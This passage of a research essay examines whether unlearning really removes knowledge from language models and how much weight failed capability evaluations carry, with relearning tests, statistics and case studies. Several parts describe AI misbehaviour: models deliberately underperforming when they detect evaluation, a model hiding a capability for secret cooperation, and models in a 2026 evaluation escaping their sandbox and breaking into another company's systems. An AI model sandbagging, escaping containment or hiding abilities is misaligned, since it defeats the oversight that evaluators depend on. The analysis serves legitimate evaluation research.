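Deeb and Roger used groups of this size, with 628 facts for training and 157 held out, mainly on Llama 3 8B. They tested RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on other text, and training on wrong answers. They mainly considered unlearning that lowered the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5%. The facts the model had learned in its original training were dates of twentieth-century events, general knowledge from MMLU, and dangerous knowledge from the WMDP benchmark, with overlapping questions removed. For all three sets, accuracy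 on the held-out facts recovered to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same fine-tuning.

The 88% figure isn't corrected for guessing. If the original model scored 70%, the unlearned model would have scored about 62%. By the calculation used for the birthdays, the original would have known 60% of the facts and the unlearned model about 49%, so roughly four-fifths of the knowledge would have survived. That is less than 88%, but it still means that the methods had mostly hidden the facts.

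The held-out dates would have been hard for the model to guess, because the wrong options were often close to the right one. The choices for the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain were 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978, and knowing about other events from the century hardly helps to choose between them. It is harder to be sure that the model couldn't have guessed the MMLU and WMDP answers, although Deeb and Roger filtered WMDP aggressively, keeping only 785 of 3,260 questions.

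Fine-tuning still brought back most of the dates even when RMU was strong enough that the model did no better than chance on unrelated material. A method designed to make fine-tuning harder also failed once enough training settings were tried.

To check that the test can do more than undo a blanket refusal to discuss a topic, Deeb and Roger built a model that hid some birthdays while still answering questions about others. They taught it the birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and ran the unlearning on the second half, so the unlearning could not remove the facts. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and training on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83%. This is a single constructed case, and Deeb and Roger expect the test to miss facts that are each hidden in a different part of the network.

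### Why late additions are easier to remove

Researchers often can't be sure what a model learned in its original training, so they fine-tune it on invented facts and then have it unlearn them. TOFU works this way. This approach can make an unlearning method look more effective than it is.

Deeb and Roger taught Llama a set of random birthdays, then applied three unlearning methods. They measured recovery, the share of the original accuracy that returned after fine-tuning. It was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. Even those low figures overstate how much the model retained, because a control model that had never learned the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same fine-tuning. If the taught model originally knew nearly all the birthdays, 35% recovery is about 34% accuracy, hardly better than the control.

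Deeb and Roger suspect that a late fine-tune makes relatively superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. A fact from the original training may have appeared in many documents and been followed by much more training, so reversing a few steps is less likely to remove all of it. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one dataset, and the result was sensitive to small flaws in that dataset. An earlier version contained a few duplicate names with different birthdays, and the test did recover the information there. When a reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to fix the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared for those two methods.

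When a developer wants to remove something from a commercial model, the model nearly always learned it during its original training. Success at removing facts about invented authors is therefore weak evidence that the same method would remove a real person's details.

### Models that never had the content

To learn how a model behaves without the content, researchers need one that was never trained on it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several such models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and the same model on unfiltered data for comparison. Their stricter filter deleted every document with at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the main training data. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects. On questions about biological threats, they did no better than chance when the tests scored each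 possible answer separately, without showing the model the options.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of text on the filtered subject, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training. A few hundred steps can usually undo such safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly undid circuit-breaking on the unfiltered model. Wikipedia articles about other subjects can't have taught that model the answers, so it must still have stored them after circuit-breaking.

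The filtered models also show how a test can mislead. An attack on their internal states was surprisingly effective at raising their multiple-choice scores, but it failed when the answer options were hidden. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Always picking the longest answer, for example, scores 46% on the full benchmark. Without a filtered model for comparison, someone who ran this attack on an unlearned model might have mistaken better guessing for recovered knowledge.

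The models also differed when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. The filtered models answered well, but the circuit-broken models still tended to fail. A person who has never heard of a virus can find its name in a paragraph, so a model's failure to do so suggests its knowledge is suppressed rather than missing.

A filter may miss relevant documents in data on this scale, so a model trained on the filtered data may still have seen some of the content. If the content is invented, researchers can make sure that a model never saw it. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) compared unlearned models with a control that had trained on the other TOFU authors but never on the ones to be forgotten. The table shows how much of the forgotten answers a small Llama model could reproduce, scored from 0 to 1, before and after fine-tuning on three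 kinds of material.

| Model | Before | After other authors | After removed authors | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, never trained on them | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| Unlearned with RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |
| Unlearned with NPO, a gentler gradient ascent | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.197 | 0.331 |
| Unlearned by deleting selected weights | 0.099 | 0.133 | 0.138 | 0.201 |

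With a control, researchers can fine-tune even on the removed facts. Fine-tuning taught the control almost nothing, so new learning can't explain why the RMU model's score quadrupled. The last row shows Chen and colleagues' own method, which sets to zero the weights that matter most for the removed content and least for everything else. The model treated this way recovered much less than the RMU model but still more than the control, and it lost some general performance.

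### What newer methods achieve

After unlearning with some recent methods, models score close to chance on the test with held-out facts. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* that most unlearning changes a model's internal states along a few directions that many texts share. Fine-tuning on any similar text restores those directions, often by more than 90%. Their method changes less common directions instead. The table shows average scores for Llama 3.1 8B on the biology questions, where guessing would give 25%.

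| Method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After training on the other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 64.0 | 29.0 | 69.0 |
| RMU | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| Xiao and colleagues' best combination | 64.0 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

The best combination barely affected general knowledge, scoring 64.5 on MMLU compared with 65.1 for the original model. It also held up well against a stronger attack that trained the unlearned model to imitate the original's internal states on the training group.

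This large improvement is what one would see if the facts were gone, but also if the method had hidden them somewhere that fine-tuning is slow to reach. Xiao and colleagues' theory mostly supports the second reading, since it predicts that fine-tuning reverses changes in the less common directions much more slowly. The biology set had only 144 questions, with about 29 held out. Xiao and colleagues chose a main setting of the method partly by how well it resisted the test, and they did not test the method against jailbreaks or rounding.

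A single good recovery of facts that the tester never taught the model is enough to show that the model retained them. If the tester recovers nothing, that shows only that the model resists the procedures tried, at the strength tried. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) gives an example, although it concerns a behaviour and not facts. One model was deceptive in only 2% to 3% of new cases after fine-tuning on ten examples of the deception that the method had removed, but in 88% after fine-tuning on 25. The fine-tuning tests in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* used 5 and 15 examples. Its method lost little of its effect in those tests, but they don't show what 25 examples would have done.

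The natural standard for unlearning is a model trained on data with the content filtered out. If an unlearned model relearns the content no faster than the filtered model learns it, even under the strongest training the tester can run, there is no sign that any of the content remains. Lee and colleagues first unlearned the content in the ordinary way, then trained a model with random weights to imitate the unlearned model's outputs, which is called distillation. In some of their experiments, the new model relearned the content almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

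Distillation works for a reason that doesn't depend on the attack. The new weights start with no information about the content and can get it only from the old model's outputs. If unlearning has stopped the content from appearing in those outputs, the new model doesn't inherit whatever the old weights still store. How well distillation works therefore depends on the unlearning before it. When RMU left a model with 6.8% accuracy on the multiplication and division it was supposed to forget, compared with 1.3% for a better method, the model distilled from it relearned them faster.

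Distillation takes much more computation than fine-tuning, because it amounts to training a model again. Lee and colleagues tried a less demanding version that only partly randomises the old weights before distillation begins. At its strongest, it matched filtering on their small models with 60% to 80% of the computation. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, they had only enough computing power to distil on 0.015% as much data as the original training had used. There, the method made dangerous knowledge slower to relearn but lowered the MMLU score by almost five points. They expect developers with more computing power to do better, and many developers already distil their models to make them cheaper to run.

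## When failure to elicit is evidence of absence

If every attack in a test fails to elicit content from an unlearned model, that is some evidence that the content is gone, although the model might still hold it. People who point out that possibility often add that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which is false if taken literally. Someone who looks through a drawer for a passport and doesn't find it has good reason to think it isn't there. After a quick look around a large house, they have much less reason to think the passport isn't in the house, but still slightly more than before they looked.

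Philosophers of science often judge such cases by the Law of Likelihood, under which an observation favours whichever hypothesis makes it more probable. If storing something makes a model at all more likely to produce it in a test, then failing the test is more probable when the model doesn't store it. The failure is therefore always some evidence of absence, and the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is right only as a warning that this evidence may be very weak. A more charitable reading of the slogan is that such evidence isn't objective, since people can reasonably disagree about its strength if nobody has measured how often the procedure finds what is there.

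The law applies to the full test result, not just to the fact that the test failed to elicit the knowledge. For example, one password-locked model scored far below chance, which was evidence that it had the knowledge.

### How much one failure counts

Let $S$ mean that the model stores the content and $F$ that the procedure fails. Let $d$ be the detection rate, and $f$ the probability that the procedure produces the content even though the model doesn't store it. By Bayes' rule,

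$$P(S \mid F) = \frac{P(S)\,(1-d)}{P(S)\,(1-d) + (1-P(S))\,(1-f)}$$

Suppose storage and absence seemed equally likely before the test, and $f$ is zero, as it nearly is for a long passage and a short prompt. After one failure at a detection rate of 90%, the probability of storage is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 9\%$$

At a detection rate of 20%, it is 0.8/1.8, or about 44%, so the test has hardly changed anything.

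Failure to elicit content is weak evidence of its absence if the procedure succeeds almost as often when the content is absent, even if its detection rate is high. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares procedures that all succeed 90% of the time against a model with the dangerous property. If a procedure succeeds 10% of the time against a model without the property, one failure lowers the probability that the property is present from 50% to 10%. If it succeeds 85% of the time, the probability falls only to 40%. Evaluators often report only how often their attacks succeed, which isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

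The WikiProfile results show that the starting probability that a fact is encoded matters just as much. When allowed to think, Gemini 3 Pro recalled about 89% of the facts it had encoded. Despite this high detection rate, most of the facts it failed to recall were still encoded, because it had encoded nearly all of them. Gemma 3 1B recalled only about a tenth of what it had encoded, so its failures were nearly worthless as evidence. Concluding from a failure that the fact was missing would still usually have been right, because the model had not encoded most of the facts.

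How low the probability must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers releasing a dangerous model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. This regulator should approve release only if the odds that the model is dangerous are at most 1 to 100. Starting from even odds, the regulator would need one failed search with a detection rate of 99%, or two independent failed searches with detection rates of 90% each.

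### Zero successes in 300 trials

Evaluators rarely know the detection rate, but they can repeat a test many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{no successes in } n \text{ attempts}) = (1-p)^n$$

If the success rate $p$ were 1%, the chance of $n$ = 300 failures in a row would be about 4.9%, and even lower for higher rates. So after 300 straight failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. More generally, the 95% upper limit after $n$ straight failures is about $3/n$, known as the rule of three. If all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, fail, the limit is 0.57%.

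Calculating the probability that the model lacks the ability requires Bayes' rule and a starting probability, so the 95% here is not that probability. Even at a success rate of 0.9%, an attacker who makes 500 attempts and can recognise a good result has about a 99% chance of getting at least one.

The limit also applies only to the procedure and tasks in the test. A different prompt may have a different success rate, and 300 failures with the first prompt put no limit on that rate. Kaur makes the same point about inputs, noting that a model could do no harm on any prompt in a benchmark and still do harm on most prompts that users send.

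The 2024 paper *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* takes the stronger view that evaluations can't establish upper limits on a model's capabilities. That seems right if the limit has to hold for every procedure anyone might invent. But Kaur shows that a clean result from a fixed procedure can be quite strong evidence. Zero harmful outputs from 520 independent prompts multiply the odds of a 0.5% harm rate over a 1% rate by nearly 14. Rare events are the main difficulty, because keeping the chance of a misleading clean result below 5% takes 299 trials if the true rate is 1 in 100, but about 300,000 if it is 1 in 100,000.

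### Are the trials independent?

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026) turns this reasoning into a formal test. The evaluator first chooses a success rate $p_0$ that would be worrying, then runs $n$ independent trials and counts the successes, $k$. The evaluator may conclude that the true rate is below $p_0$ only if $k$ or fewer successes would be improbable at a rate of $p_0$. With $p_0$ at 1% and the usual 5% significance level, this takes 299 trials if none succeeds and 473 if one does.

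They also describe a sequential version, which checks the evidence as trials come in and stops once it is strong enough. When the ability is truly absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average. An evaluator who tests for many abilities at once needs a stricter standard for each, because one of them may pass by luck. With ten abilities and the simplest correction, each ability needs 528 trials instead of 299.

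Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings rested on too few trials to support the policy claims made from them. One result in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet illustrates the problem. Anthropic would rule out a certain level of software-engineering ability if the model succeeded in fewer than 20% of trials on a task that involves removing near-duplicates from a file. It succeeded in 4 of 30, or 13%. But if the true success rate were exactly 20%, four or fewer successes would happen about a quarter of the time, and the result is compatible with rates up to about 28% by the usual statistical standard. Anthropic described the score as close to the threshold, and it had other evidence.

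All of these calculations assume independent trials. Repeated attempts at the same prompt are independent in one sense, because the model starts each one with the same probabilities and no memory of the others. But the attempts share a prompt, a set of tools and often a task, so they can all fail for the same reason. The 30 trials all used one task, so even 3,000 more on that task would have revealed little about the model's performance on others.

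Statisticians have a rough correction for trials that come in groups. If each group has $m$ trials and $\rho$ is the correlation within groups, the effective number of trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose an evaluator writes 12 questions and tries 25 rewordings of each. If the correlation between rewordings of the same question is only 0.1, the 300 attempts count as about 88 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from about 1% to about 3.4%. Kaur cautions that using this effective number in the formula gives only an approximation. When a red team adapts each prompt to the previous reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts.

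Grouping matters less when the result is far from the threshold. Anthropic also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 42 harder programming problems and found that it solved an average of 23% of them over 20 attempts each. The threshold was 50%. Even if the 840 attempts count as only 42 trials, the standard error is at most about 8 percentage points, so chance can hardly explain the 27-point gap.

If a flaw affects every trial, the results alone can't reveal it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a faulty tool or an unsuitable prompt would make the model fail every time, whatever it can do. If we initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model had the ability, a million failures would still leave about a 9% chance that it does. The same limit applies if the model might detect that it is being evaluated and deliberately underperform on every trial. More trials reduce only the uncertainty due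 to chance, which is often not the main reason to doubt a negative result.

### Capability tests that elicited too little

The best-known example of weak elicitation is probably the buffer-overflow test on which Google's Project Zero team raised the top score from 0.05 to 1.00. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a blog post (Stein-Perlman, 2025), presents it as a case of Meta using extremely poor elicitation. The test comes from *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a Meta benchmark paper that covered several companies' models, and it was OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo that scored 0.05.

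Bhatt and colleagues gave each model short programs with security flaws and asked for an input that would exploit them. None of the models did very well, and they concluded that the models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense" in their current state. But the models had to reply with the input alone. Glazunov and Brand point out that the models couldn't write out any reasoning or run the program to see what happened.

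Glazunov and Brand repeated the original test and compared it with their own set-up, Naptime, which let the model reason, browse the code, run Python and use a debugger. The table shows buffer-overflow scores for the best of one, ten or 20 attempts.

| Model and set-up | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, original prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
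| Gemini 1.5 Pro, original prompt | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Naptime | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The jump from 0.05 to 1.00 therefore came from both better tools and more attempts, but mostly from the tools. With the original prompt, every success was only a partial solution worth half marks, so Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at around 0.50 however many attempts they ran. More attempts would have made the estimate more precise, but it would still have badly understated what the model could do. Wording also mattered, because the prompt never mentioned that the model had to exploit a flaw. Adding a sentence to say so raised the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 over 20 attempts with Naptime.

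The low scores were poor evidence for Meta's practical conclusion, but the conclusion may still have been correct. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought that models needed substantial progress before they could have much effect on security researchers' daily work.

Better elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. On a second set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 with Naptime, but some of the programs had an unintended flaw that was much easier to trigger than the intended one. When Glazunov and Brand removed the flaw, the score fell to 0.55.

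The other frequently cited case concerns RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's system card gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a score of 0.24 on four of the tasks, where 0 means no improvement on a supplied solution and 1 means matching an expert. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic got 0.21 for the previous Sonnet model, but METR had already got 0.51 for that model on the same tasks. The gap between the two testers' scores for the previous model was about ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

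Elicitation may not explain all of this gap. Anthropic had modified the tasks and warned that, because its infrastructure was different, its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes weaker elicitation was the reason but allows that Anthropic may have had a good excuse. Either way, 0.24 is a poor guide to the most the model could have achieved.

Even the scoring rule can make a large difference. Stein-Perlman reports that Google DeepMind first published a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, when it counted a single attempt, and later about 0.72, when it counted several. The higher figure is more relevant if users can tell which attempt worked, as they often can with code, but otherwise it overstates what they would get.

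Weak elicitation can still be a problem with much newer models, as AISI's caution about GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy in 2026 suggests. Outsiders usually can't check how serious the problem is. In a preliminary review of nine public reports from AI developers, Kaur found only one result for which the developer gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

Weak tests also delay the discovery of new abilities. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model an evaluation as a series of tests ordered by how dangerous an ability they detect. The estimate of a model's danger is the highest level at which it passes a test. If $y_t$ is the true level and $r(u)$ is the sensitivity of the tests around level $u$, the probability that the estimate is no higher than $y$ is

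$$F(y) = \exp\left(-\int_{y}^{y_t} r(u)\, du\right)$$

Suppose the sensitivity is 2 per unit of danger at every level. A model half a unit above a critical threshold then has a 37% chance of testing below it, while a model two units above has about a 2% chance. A negative result is therefore least reliable when a model has only just become dangerous. Bova and colleagues assume that a model never passes a test above its true level, but the unintended flaw in the hacking tests suggests that this isn't always true.

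### Bounding what an adversary could elicit

A common reply is that evaluators only have to find as much of what a model stores as a realistic attacker would. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains that a red team, a group the developer asks to attack the model, stands in for the people the developer is worried about. If a red team with at least their skill and resources fails, they would probably fail too. Redwood's example compares a red team of 100 full-time contractors with the likely number of terrorists who would act alone.

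This is a good reply, but it changes the conclusion of the converse argument from "the model doesn't store it" to "this attacker couldn't get it out". It also changes the second premise, since the procedure now needs a high detection rate only for what the attacker could find, not for everything stored. When AISI designs elicitation experiments, it similarly considers the expertise and computing power of different kinds of attacker.

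Anthropic's 2025 system card describes a bioweapons trial in which participants wrote acquisition plans with or without a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that had no safeguards. With the model, average scores rose from 24% to 50% in one group and from 27% to 57% in the other. Both were about 2.1 times as high, below the 2.8 times that Anthropic considered acceptable. But one participant scored 91%. An average doesn't limit what the most capable user can do, and that user may matter most.

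The bound fails when attackers make many more attempts than the red team. After 300 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be nearly 1%. If 10,000 people each try once, up to about 100 might succeed, even if none is more skilled than the red team.

The inference also fails when elicitation methods improve. *Safety Cases* argues that developers need a large margin of safety, because someone may later build a scaffold that makes a harmless model dangerous. If the weights stay on the developer's servers, Redwood suggests repeating the evaluation as methods advance and responding if the model becomes more dangerous. A developer can't withdraw weights it has published, and no red team can try everything that researchers around the world might try. The same problem arises if the weights are stolen.

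In a third case, the model itself is the adversary. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes evaluations of dangerous capabilities as tests of what a model enables some actor, possibly the model itself, to accomplish. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. A human red team can show what people could get the model to do, but the model may be capable of strategies that no person would think of or could demonstrate.

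Redwood therefore treats this as a separate problem, in which evaluators have to limit what a model that hid its abilities in the test might do in deployment. Fine-tuning helps only if the model also underperforms on the training tasks. If evaluators train on five of ten dangerous tasks and test on the other five, a model that underperforms only on secretly cooperating with other models will keep hiding that ability if the task is in the test group. Redwood doubted that the models available at the time could do this reliably, but those models are now old.

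### Evidence that doesn't depend on elicitation

Some of the best evidence of absence comes from knowing a model's architecture and training data. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that these are enough to show that GPT-2 can't process audio, so no test is needed. Similarly, a model whose training ended in 2023 can't have memorised a novel written in 2025, even if it imitates the author well.

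For other content, training records are only as reliable as the search through them. A search for exact copies can miss translations and near-duplicates, as the retraining experiments showed. Training a model on filtered data comes closer to guaranteeing that content is absent, particularly when the content is specific. Records are weaker evidence about abilities, because a model can combine skills learned from harmless material. It can also infer a fact that no document states, as one did with the secret word "gold".

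Capacity limits show that a model has lost most of its training text, but usually not which parts. They are mainly useful for setting the prior probability in Bayes' rule. If a training set holds 500 times as much information as the weights can, a randomly chosen passage has at most about a 0.2% chance of being stored in full, assuming that all passages carry similar amounts of information and share none of it. After a few failed attempts to extract the passage, there is little reason to suspect that the model stores it. The same failures would be much less convincing for a famous novel, because it is not a random choice.

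Testing with planted content still involves elicitation, but it lets evaluators measure the detection rate instead of assuming it. Kaur calls for this kind of test, using a positive control, which is a reference model known to have the ability. Kaur says that developers often build such models but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds on them. Planting more cases allows a stronger conclusion. If evaluators plant something in 20 models and find it in all 20, they can say with 95% confidence that the detection rate is at least 86%. A failure on the real model then lowers a 50% prior chance that it stores the content to about 12% or less. If they find it in 100 out of 100, the detection rate is at least 97% at the same confidence, and the remaining chance of storage is about 3% or less.

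These figures apply only if the real content would be about as easy to find as the planted content. Detection rates have varied greatly with how researchers hid an ability, so the 20 models should use different hiding methods rather than the same password lock. Redwood thinks that a few varied examples would help a lot, especially if they confirm a theory of why the procedure works. But researchers can plant only what they already know how to elicit, so there may be no way to build a suitable test case for an ability that nobody has seen the model use.
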